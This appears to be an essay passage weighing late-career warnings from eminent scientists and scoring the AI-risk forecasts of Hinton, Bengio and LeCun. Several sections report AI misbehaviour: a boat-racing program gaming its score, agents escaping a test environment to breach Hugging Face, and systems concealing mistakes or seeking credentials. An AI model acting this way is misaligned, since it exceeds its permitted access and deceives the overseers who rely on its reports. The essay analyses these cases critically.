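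The article was a striking change for Kissinger, who had made his name in the 1950s with a book on how to fight a limited nuclear war. Shultz changed much less, since he had supported President Reagan's 1986 talks on abolishing nuclear weapons. Many other former officials endorsed the proposal. Harold Brown, another former secretary of defense, and John Deutch, a former director of the CIA, replied in the same newspaper that aiming for abolition would hinder useful smaller steps. The four men had given reasons that other specialists could dispute, so nobody needed to discuss their ages.

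### Late turns towards reassurance

The physicist Frederick Seitz was president of the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1960s. From the late 1970s he was a paid adviser to the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and helped it distribute money for medical research. In his eighties he became one of the best-known American sceptics about climate change. In 1998 he wrote a letter accompanying a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. The Academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition.

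Seitz's case shows that an eminent old man speaking outside his own field can also be wrong when he plays down a danger, though Seitz was not reversing an earlier alarm about the climate. His critics often bring up the tobacco money, which is a good reason to distrust what he said about smoking but a weaker reason to distrust him on the climate. Climate scientists had a better answer to him in the evidence of warming.

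James Lovelock, the British chemist known for the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the earth and its living things as one self-regulating system, reversed himself on climate change. In 2006, aged 86, he wrote that it would kill billions of people before the end of the century and leave a few breeding pairs in the Arctic. In a 2012 interview with MSNBC, aged 92, he said he had been alarmist and had extrapolated too far. He still expected the earth to warm, but more slowly.

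Lovelock said that he could admit a mistake because he worked alone, whereas a university or government scientist might fear losing funding. Hinton's defenders make the same argument about his retirement, but in Lovelock's case it favours a scientist who became *less* worried. But independence does not guarantee accuracy. Without an employer, Lovelock correctly said that his 2006 forecast had gone well beyond what most climate scientists expected, but he also said in 2012 that nothing much was happening yet, and the following decade was the warmest on record.

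### Norbert Wiener and the machine that wins on points

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. At 65, he published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science* (Wiener, 1960), which gave a warning that AI researchers would still recognize. He had presented it as a lecture a few months earlier, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper report headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil".

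Wiener argued that a machine could do harm without malice, by following the rules it was given. The historian Sungook Hong notes in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) that Wiener distinguished the industrial machines of the nineteenth century from newer ones with some capacity for thought and communication. Suppose a government has a machine learn to win a war game by trying out strategies and keeping those that score well under the rules. If the rules leave out something the government cares about, the best-scoring strategy may sacrifice it. Such a machine might win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival, according to a passage reproduced in *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong. People may also notice too late, because learning machines may develop strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers",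 according to the subtitle of Wiener's article.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program learned from experience, replied in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* gives his main argument, that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by rules the programmer wrote.

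Samuel's reply did not refute Wiener's argument. Wiener's war-game machine causes a disaster because it has no will of its own and follows its rules perfectly. Samuel also allowed for subsidiary intentions, which was the step Wiener's argument needed. Engineers have since seen the problem on a small scale. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets, and the program learned to circle through the same few targets instead of finishing the race.

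Twenty years later, Samuel (1981) wrote about Wiener again in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. He praised one of Wiener's earlier papers as "level-headed" and contrasted it with the 1960 article. This time he also referred to Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation", a remark about the man that suggests a sensible scientist had become fixated as he aged.

Wiener did not reverse his views late in his career. In 1949 he wrote an essay on the risks of smart machines, *The Machine Age*, for the *New York Times*, which never printed it, according to the essay's archive page. In an even earlier passage, which appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that he and his colleagues were in an uncomfortable moral position because they had started a science with great possibilities for good and evil and could not suppress it. He was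 in his early fifties then. His later tone was not always dark. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, published in U.S. News & World Report, he said that there was definitely a danger of machines getting the upper hand, but he blamed people's "intellectual laziness".

### Joseph Weizenbaum and John McCarthy

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, published when he was 53, he argued that people should not hand some tasks to computers even if computers can do them.

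John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford University's AI laboratory, circulated a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. In an early draft, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made his view hard to determine. Some later readers have agreed with this criticism of the book. The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), for example, found it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory when he reread it.

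McCarthy also wrote about Weizenbaum himself. He traced the book's style and politics to the "new left", the radical movement of the 1960s, and hinted that a struggle over academic jobs at MIT lay behind the book. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) called the hint about jobs indecent and compared the label "new left" to earlier uses of "commie".

Weizenbaum then answered McCarthy's summary point by point. He denied having said that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. He had written that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence, but that it would always be alien to human intelligence because computers and people learn from different experiences. He feared that a psychotherapy patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as an object, and he doubted that such treatment could count as a cure.

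Two days later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) conceded that the personal remarks needed changes. He said that the sentence about the new left was not central and that he would have to remove it unless he could put it more clearly, and that he should rephrase the comment on academic politics. He also withdrew a claim about science as the main source of knowledge after Weizenbaum pointed out that nobody learns who his father is from science. On the main issue, he argued that different experience need not make a computer's mind alien, since deaf and blind people have very different experiences from others but develop similar views of the world.

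McCarthy proposed a public debate with Weizenbaum that would leave out politics, academic rivalries and the sources of either man's views. The exchange improved once both men dropped those subjects. McCarthy also complained, fairly, that Weizenbaum had attacked some research partly by associating it with the Defense Department. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"*, Benjamin Kuipers (1976) told McCarthy that "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" obscured the book's important concerns. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976), who worked at McCarthy's university, thought that even readers who were not alarmed could use the book to sharpen their moral criteria.

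Much of Weizenbaum's case is moral and no experiment will settle it, but he also predicted that governments would use speech recognition for snooping once it worked. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency was converting recorded speech into searchable text.

McCarthy also wrote that if one of his ideas had not won acceptance within ten years or so, he could usually find something wrong with it. If the young Hinton had judged his own ideas that way, he would have given up neural networks in the 1980s.

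### I. J. Good's unread biography

The British statistician I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing to break German codes during the Second World War. In a 1965 paper, he introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at everything, including designing machines, builds still better ones. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

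In 1998 Good received an award from the IEEE Computer Society and wrote a short biography of himself for the occasion, but nobody read it aloud. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* reports that his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, kept a copy and gave it to the filmmaker James Barrat. Writing in the third person, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

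New Statesman (2023) describes this as a radical change of stance. Good's conclusion did change a lot, but he had worried about the subject for decades. His 1965 paper called the machine the last invention people need make only *provided* that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. People who quote the passage often omit that condition. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) emphasized the dangers as well as the promise and proposed an association to deal with them. Even the biography's line about man building the machine "in his own image" comes from the 1965 paper, printed as Good (1966).

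Good's note is useful because an attention incentive can't explain it. He was 81, he did not publish his doubt, and the IEEE Computer Society's online profile, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, does not mention it. But because the note was private, it is also weak evidence about machines. Good gave only one reason, in one sentence, and it concerns international politics, on which a statistician has no special authority. No critic challenged his argument or his credibility, because nobody knew about the note. It became public only because Barrat, who was writing a book on the dangers of AI, went looking for Good's views and found a note that matched his own.

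### Four features compared

Four features might help a listener tell good late-career statements from bad ones: whether the speaker is talking about their own field, whether others can check the claim, what the speaker gains or loses by making it, and whether active colleagues agree.

| Speaker and age | Own field? | Checkable? | Gain or loss | Active colleagues | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
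| Pauling, late 60s onwards | No | Yes | Defended his own remedy | Mostly disagreed | Mostly wrong |
| Montagnier, 77 | Partly | Yes | Published in his own journal | Disagreed | No good support |
| Rickover, 82 | Reactors only | In part | Hurt his legacy; had a grievance | The Navy kept its ships | One key claim false |
| Shultz and others, 68–86 | Yes | Reasons open to dispute | Little either way | Divided | Undecided |
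| Seitz on climate, 80s | No | Yes | No plain personal gain | Disagreed | Wrong |
| Lovelock, 92 | Partly | Yes | Admitted an error | Agreed in part | Half right |
| Wiener, 65 | Yes | Yes, on a small scale | Little either way | Divided | Mechanism confirmed |
| Weizenbaum, 53 | Computers, not ethics | In part | Angered colleagues | Divided | One prediction right |
| Good, 81 | Partly | No, a bare assertion | None, since it was private | Unaware of it | Undecided |

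The best way to tell these cases apart is by whether the scientist's colleagues disagreed. Pauling, Montagnier and Seitz all contradicted specialists who already had relevant evidence. This comparison is partly circular, because people today judge the three men wrong largely on the word of those same specialists. It is less so for Pauling, since the trials could have come out in his favour. Specialists can also be wrong collectively, as Moniz's prize shows.

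Whether speakers are talking about their own field is a less reliable guide, as Ignarro's case shows. Whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest is less reliable still, since Rickover and Lovelock both said things that embarrassed them and each was wrong about something important. Pauling and Rickover made claims that could be checked, so others could find their errors without guessing at their motives. Age doesn't distinguish those who were right from those who were wrong in this group. These are only hints, because the cases are few and were all chosen for being well known. Active researchers are divided on existential risk from AI, so their views, the most useful of the four features, don't clearly favor either side.

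### Clarke's first law

In 1962, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. Clarke joked that in physics "elderly" means over thirty.

Clarke's rule that distinguished elderly scientists are almost certainly right when they call something possible fits poorly with Pauling's claim that vitamin C could prevent nearly half of all colds, and with Montagnier's that water could carry signals from DNA that was no longer there. The second half of the rule, that they are very probably wrong when they call something impossible, fits a little better. Samuel, at 58, wrote that a machine cannot act until someone has told it how to proceed. Programs now learn methods that nobody specified, although people still set up the training.

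Clarke drew on famous mistakes, such as those of experts who had ruled out aeroplanes and space travel. Few people remember the many elderly physicists who correctly told inventors that their perpetual-motion machines would not work. Isaac Asimov, another science-fiction writer, later added the exception that distinguished elderly scientists are probably right when they reject an idea that the public enthusiastically supports.

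Applied to AI, the rule depends on how the speaker phrases his warning. Clarke would trust "Machines may take over" because it claims that something is possible, but he would doubt Good's statement that people *cannot* prevent machines from taking over, because it claims that something is impossible. He would also doubt Huang's "0% chance" and any flat statement that a particular method can never produce human-level intelligence. The rule doesn't help with Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of disaster, because accepting that a disaster is possible doesn't tell a listener whether the chance is one in five or one in five million.

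## The records and interests of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Nobody can yet check Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of disaster, but he, Bengio and LeCun have all made other predictions that can be checked. A fair comparison judges all three men by the exact wording, date, deadline and outcome of each prediction. Remarks made after the outcome earn no credit, and if a man later says he meant something narrower, his original words still count.

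### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in autumn 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "just completely obvious" that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, and added that it might take ten. Gans, an economist who was there, noticed how confident Hinton sounded. Neither Bengio nor Richard Sutton, who were on stage with him, objected.

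The first deadline passed in 2021 and the second in the autumn of 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Christoph Herpfer as saying that the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years and that there is still a huge shortage.

In May 2025, Hinton admitted to Lohr (2025) a mistake in his prediction that AI would replace radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Lohr's article, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, describes the technology as more of a help than a threat to radiologists at the Mayo Clinic.

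Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiology failed as he worded it. His advice to stop training radiologists fits badly with the narrower meaning, that software would merely read images well, because such software would have left new radiologists plenty to do. An American doctor needs about five years after medical school to become a radiologist, so stopping in 2016 made sense only if software would soon do the whole job.

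Hinton's best defence is that the number of radiologists doesn't show what the software can do. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, a forum post, points out that legal, billing and insurance rules protect radiologists from automation. A comment in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed judging his prediction by whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, except where regulations require a doctor. His prediction probably fails that test too. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the researcher Pranav Rajpurkar said "We're not there yet" about systems that could manage the range of tasks a senior trainee handles.

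The forecast may also have done harm. A trainee doctor wrote in The New Republic that he knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. His account lends some support to Huang's complaint that alarming forecasts hurt people, although the profession grew anyway.

### What LeCun said language models could not do

LeCun's doubts about AI replacing radiologists were sound, but they aren't evidence of forecasting skill, because the result was already clear when he shared them. PulseAugur's *Yann LeCun questions AI's impact on radiology job market* reports that he shared a comment by the writer James Pethokoukis, who noted that demand for radiologists had risen and that their average pay had passed $500,000 a year.

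LeCun has made specific forecasts about language models. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. He said that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released 14 months later, could answer questions like this correctly. LeCun could reply that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding, but then no one could use his example to test his claim.

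In 2023 LeCun offered a mathematical argument that language models would always be unreliable. They write one word (or part of a word) at a time. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course for good, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 100 words comes out right about 90% of the time, but one of 5,000 words does so less than 1% of the time.

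The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Newer models can notice a mistake and go back. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which require long proofs. The agents that attacked the company Hugging Face a year later also carried out a complicated task over many steps.

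LeCun described the limits of large language models (LLMs) more carefully in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive. He said they cannot plan because they lack a "world model" that could predict the results of an action. He also said they need training for every kind of question, and because the possible questions are endless, some unusual ones will always produce nonsense. He acknowledged that some systems now search for answers by generating many candidates and using a second network to pick the best, but he said these are "no longer pure LLMs".

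This is much like Hinton's explanation that he meant only image analysis. The narrower claim may be true, but a listener learns less from it about the products companies sell. If "language model" excludes any system with search added, LeCun's claim does not cover what such a system can do.

LeCun was right, however, about the importance of learning by prediction. In a 2016 lecture he compared intelligence to a cake, most of which would be learning of this kind, without a human labelling each example. Engineers now train language models in this way. He had expected the method to succeed with video, and he admitted to Manyika that he was surprised by how well it worked for text. His most useful open forecast can be checked in 2030. In January 2025 he said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central part of an AI system.

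### Why Bengio resisted the arguments

Bengio has made fewer forecasts that anyone can check against outcomes. In 2023 he shortened his timescale for human-level AI from perhaps 50 years to between five and 20. Fortune (2023) reports that he had already warned for years about automated weapons, lost jobs and biased data.

In April 2026 Bengio explained to the podcaster Rob Wiblin why he had not taken loss of control seriously. Wiblin had quoted him calling such worries "ridiculous" in 2019. Bengio thought he had been talking about the *Terminator* films, with their time travel and robots. But he admitted to a more serious reason. He had hidden behind the belief that the danger was far off and that people would enjoy the benefits of AI long before then.

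Bengio had already known the arguments about AI risk for more than a decade. He had read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on the subject in 2019, and one of his students, David Krueger, had discussed the arguments with him. But he was working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. He told Wiblin that money was not his motive.

Bengio said that after ChatGPT appeared, love for his children overcame the wish that had kept him from seeing the danger, because for most people reason alone is too weak to overcome an emotion. A critic could reply that if one emotion stopped him from seeing the danger, another might now stop him from seeing reasons for calm. Bengio's partial answer is that he hoped someone would reassure him and talked to people who thought everything would be fine, but their arguments did not convince him. He also said he might be wrong and hopes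 he is.

The only evidence for this account is Bengio's own word, and people often misjudge why they changed their minds. Wiblin was also uneasy about such explanations. He said it frustrated him when critics attributed his worries to reading too much science fiction, so he did not expect to persuade them by explaining away their beliefs. Bengio agreed that people who favour caution have to answer the arguments against it one by one.

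If the account is accurate, at least one of the most eminent researchers had heard the case for worry and put it aside because it was unpleasant. That would make the calm among senior researchers before 2023 weaker evidence of safety, though it doesn't show that the others did the same.

### The forecasts side by side

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
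| Hinton, 1970s onwards | Neural networks would work | None | Right |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning would do better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Failed as worded |
| Hinton, May 2023 | Machines would be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | 2028 to 2043 | Open |
| Hinton, November 2026 | "we'll see Chernobyl" | End of 2027 | Open |
| Bengio, before 2023 | Human-level AI was perhaps 50 years away | About 2070 | Open, but he withdrew it |
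| Bengio, 2023 | It was 5 to 20 years away | 2028 to 2043 | Open |
| LeCun, 2016 | Most learning would be by prediction | None | Largely right |
| LeCun, January 2022 | Text alone would never teach a model that an object moves with its table | Never | Failed within 14 months |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Nobody sensible would build AI systems around language models | January 2030 | Open |

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all bet early on neural networks, so that record doesn't help a listener choose between them. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* credits Hinton with a 1986 method for predicting the next word in a sequence, the idea behind today's language models. LeCun told Manyika that Bengio's laboratory drew attention to another essential technique.

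Hinton and LeCun have each made one forecast that clearly failed, Hinton by expecting too much of AI and LeCun by expecting too little. Both sounded certain. Two failures are too few to show who is the better forecaster, but they are a reason to distrust both men when they call something obvious or impossible.

Hinton and LeCun also disagree about jobs, where their predictions will be tested sooner. Baab (2025), in *The 'godfather of AI' says the AI jobs wipeout is just beginning*, reports Hinton's warning that the real disruption may only be starting. In May 2026, LeCun called such forecasts wrong. Angelo (2026), in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*, found that no mass loss of jobs had yet appeared and that unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 had fallen from 9.2% in September 2025 to 6.4% in March. That favours LeCun so far, although six months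 of employment figures are little guide to the following years.

### A Chernobyl by the end of 2027

Hinton made his most testable warning in an interview that *The Guardian* published on 3 November 2026. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, quotes him as saying "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl", which sets a deadline of 31 December 2027.

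Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* gives Hinton's two examples of such a crisis, an AI-assisted attack on the power supply and an outage that disrupts the financial system for a week. He did not mean a nuclear accident. He thought people could recover from the crisis and that it would make world leaders "sit up and take notice".

These examples leave plenty of room to argue later about whether the forecast came true. Khaama Press reports that the comparison with Chernobyl concerns scale, but Hinton gave no minimum for deaths, financial cost or homes without power. Landymore adds that AI might act alone or under criminals' direction. It is unclear whether the forecast would count as correct if a gang used a chatbot to write part of the software for an otherwise ordinary attack.

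To score the forecast fairly, people would have to agree on the terms now. They might require an official investigation to find that AI was essential to an attack that either cut power to several million people for more than a day or stopped a country's payment system for a week. A large blackout alone would not be enough, because Spain and Portugal lost power for much of a day in April 2025 without any sign of a cyberattack.

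The forecast is bolder than what Hinton said a year earlier. NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* reports that he then thought humanity might *need* a "Chernobyl moment" to understand the danger. Between the two statements, AI agents broke into several organisations' systems. UNIAN's *На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль*, a Ukrainian news report, cites an October 2026 *Axios* article in which other specialists also expected a first AI disaster, within six to 12 months.

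If the disaster happens, it will be evidence that Hinton understands the near-term danger, although people who correctly predict extreme events can have poor records overall. If it doesn't happen, he will have two failed forecasts with short deadlines, and it will be reasonable to discount his next one heavily. Neither result will show whether AI could cause human extinction.

### What the 10 to 20 percent refers to

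Reporters have attached Hinton's figure to different events. According to TechSpot, in April 2025 it was the chance of AI eventually taking control from people. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*, describes it as the chance of AI wiping out humans after someone develops superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people. Scribner describes it as the chance of societal collapse, and NDTV Profit as the chance of catastrophic harm.

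An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence, a 30% chance that it then takes control, and a 50% chance that a takeover kills everyone. The overall chance of a takeover is 15%, and so is the chance of extinction *if* someone builds superintelligence, but the overall chance of extinction is 7.5%. Some of the variation may come from journalists rather than Hinton, but anyone who quotes the figure should say which event it describes.

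Hinton also said in 2024 that he personally thought the risk was above 50 percent, but that he gave 10 to 20 percent to take account of people he knew who were less worried. Averaging his public figure with LeCun's much lower one may therefore count the sceptics twice.

In September 2026, Hinton told NDTV that the number was more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate. He thereby conceded Huang's point that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist gives it. But he told *The Guardian*, as quoted by Common Dreams, that the purpose of the numbers is "to say this is a serious risk". He pointed out that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and he denied that he was predicting extinction.

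The bus example shows why a 10% risk would matter, but not that the risk is that high. People board buses because a crash is very unlikely, and few would want to slow AI development if the chance of disaster were one in a million. Hinton therefore still needs his arguments about copied networks and machines that seek control, which others can examine.

But Bengio doesn't need a precise figure to argue for precautions. He told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable to him. Anyone who agrees would want precautions whether the risk was 1% or 20%. Their disagreement with Huang is over whether the risk is large enough to matter at all.

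Events up to November 2026 don't test either estimate. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 15%, spread evenly over 30 years, three years without one should lower the estimate only to about 14%. Huang's forecast will appear correct every year unless the catastrophe happens.

If governments act and no disaster follows, that would not settle the question either, because Hinton could say that the precautions worked and Huang could say that they were unnecessary. Hinton told Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating people but that humans could still do a lot to prevent it.

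Other central claims are just as hard to test for now. Nobody has built a machine smarter than people in every respect, so nobody knows from observation whether one would seek control. Bengio is working on "Scientist AI", a design that would estimate what is true instead of imitating or pleasing people. He says he can prove that, under certain conditions, it would have an extremely small chance of causing harm of its own accord. Mathematicians can check the proof, but engineers would have to build a working system to show that they can meet the conditions.

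### What the Hugging Face attack supports

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to Clubic's French news report *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?*. NDTV Profit quotes Hinton as saying the agents had communicated through a message board not meant for that purpose.

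The attack is good evidence that agents can exceed the limits their developers set, and that many of them can work together to do it. It also fits part of Hinton's earlier argument, that a system pursuing a goal may seek more access because access helps it reach that goal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and judged that it seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

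Hinton deserves some credit for describing this mechanism in 2023, though he did not predict when it would occur. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI disclosed six further incidents in September, including systems that concealed mistakes or tried to obtain passwords and other credentials without permission. Google acknowledged that its agents had entered three real companies' systems during a test.

But the attack is weak evidence about extinction. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, so the hacking did not come from a general tendency to seek power, and people discovered the break-in. To cause extinction, a system would also have to find a way to kill everyone and keep people from stopping it, and the agents did neither in July.

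Many people who think extinction very unlikely would also expect hacking agents to escape from a poorly sealed test. Suppose such an escape had a 90% chance of happening by now if the danger of extinction is serious and a 60% chance if it isn't (both numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so someone who had put the chance of serious danger at 10% should raise it to about 14%. The same person might reasonably go from doubting that agents sometimes break out of their limits to being nearly certain of it.

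LeCun's supporters can also cite the attack as some support for his views, because he has called language models intrinsically unsafe, but it is harder to reconcile with his claim that these models cannot plan. He could answer that the agents were not pure language models, but network operators still have to defend against the agents that exist.

Știrile ProTV, a Romanian broadcaster, reports that Hinton compares the attack with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted without killing anyone. Chernobyl exploded seven years later. The comparison doesn't support his deadline, though. Chernobyl had a different type of reactor in a different country, and a warning that people heed can make a larger disaster less likely. American regulators tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, and no American reactor has since had an accident like Chernobyl's.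 OpenAI has reacted too, and now trains its models on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet, according to Clubic.

### What each man stands to gain

An interest is documented if public records or the researcher's own statements show it. A documented interest gives listeners a reason to examine particular claims more closely, even when nobody knows how strongly it affects the researcher.

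Hinton's documented financial interests mostly favour the AI industry. Rogelberg reports that Hinton sold his company DNNresearch to Google ten years before he left Google in 2023. The price was reportedly $44 million, which he shared with two former students. He was also an early investor in Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models. If alarm about AI reduced the value of such companies, he could lose money. Nobody has shown how much he now holds, so the size of any loss is unknown.

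Hinton's prizes gave him an audience as well as money. Disconnect reports that he donated half his share of the 2024 Nobel prize money to Water First, which trains Indigenous people in Ontario to run safe water systems. The full prize was worth 1.45 million Canadian dollars and he split it equally with Hopfield, so he donated about 360,000 Canadian dollars. His speaking income isn't public.

Bengio was the only one of the three who did not take a job with a large technology company, according to Fortune. He did help found Element AI, a Montreal start-up that the software company ServiceNow bought in 2020. His main interest today is LawZero. Wiblin says it has raised about $35 million in donations so far, hopes to reach hundreds of millions with government support, and would need billions to build a model as large as the leading ones. Its first backers included the Future of Life Institute,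 which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk.

LawZero's donors have to believe that the danger is real and that Bengio's method, Scientist AI, can reduce it. The second belief deserves at least as much scrutiny as the first, because Bengio was warning about AI before LawZero existed, but his confidence in Scientist AI has grown while he has been raising money for it. His new mathematical work may justify that confidence, and specialists can judge the work without guessing at his motives.

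LeCun worked for Meta from 2013 until late 2025. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs and a professor at New York University. While he was at Meta, his low estimate of AI's danger suited the company, but his claim that language models were a dead end did not, because Meta was spending heavily on them. That made the claim unusually credible. The claim now suits him, since AMI Labs is developing an alternative, but he was already making it years before he founded the company.

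Huang has the most obvious interest, which Hinton cites against him. Huang owns many Nvidia shares, and slower AI development could reduce chip sales.

| Person | Documented interest | Claim it favours | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Sold a company to Google; invested in Cohere | AI is safe enough to sell | The money came before his warnings |
| Bengio | LawZero needs donors | The danger is real and Scientist AI can reduce it | His warnings came two years before LawZero |
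| LeCun at Meta | Employer builds AI | The danger is small | He had the job before the 2023 dispute |
| LeCun at AMI Labs | Company builds an alternative to language models | Language models are a dead end | The claim came before the company |
| Huang | Sells AI chips | Development should continue quickly | The business came before his reassurances |

An interest that someone acquires after forming a view can't explain why he formed it, but can make him slower to give it up. Listeners should therefore look most closely at what Bengio and LeCun have said since founding their organisations.

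Prestige doesn't separate the four men. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Huang were all among the winners of the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering.

### Motives that nobody has documented

People on both sides go beyond these facts and guess at their opponents' motives. The linguist Emily Bender told Disconnect that people like Hinton would rather imagine themselves fighting a science-fiction villain than examine their own part in present harms. According to Știrile ProTV, Hinton told *The Guardian* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks but prefer to make money. Both may be right, but neither can observe other people's motives, so such guesses deserve much less weight than a shareholding or a salary.

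LeCun told Manyika he was proud that neural networks had saved lives by making automatic braking in cars possible. Bengio has admitted that a similar feeling once misled him, but that is evidence only about Bengio, so it would be just as much a guess to say that pride prevents LeCun from seeing the danger.

Even when a speaker's self-interest is documented, listeners can't tell from that alone which way to correct for it. In Angelo's article, LeCun advises people not to listen to chief executives because they have a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. Hinton thinks Huang's interest leads him to make AI seem harmless. Both can be right, because a seller may exaggerate a product's abilities and play down its dangers.

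Hinton describes his motive as duty. Știrile ProTV reports that in the documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, he says his reputation makes him a spokesman and he must use it to the full for this cause. The number of interviews he gives isn't enough to confirm this, because someone who simply enjoyed attention would also give many.

What Hinton says in interviews is slightly better evidence of his motives. Someone who wanted only publicity would have little reason to call his most quoted number a gut feeling or to tell *The Guardian* that he is no "doomer". In the same *Guardian* interview, however, he called Donald Trump a "corrupt, senile felon", an insult that was bound to attract headlines and did nothing to explain the danger of AI. Hinton, who is 78, was also attacking an old man's mind, although his own critics say that he is too old to trust.
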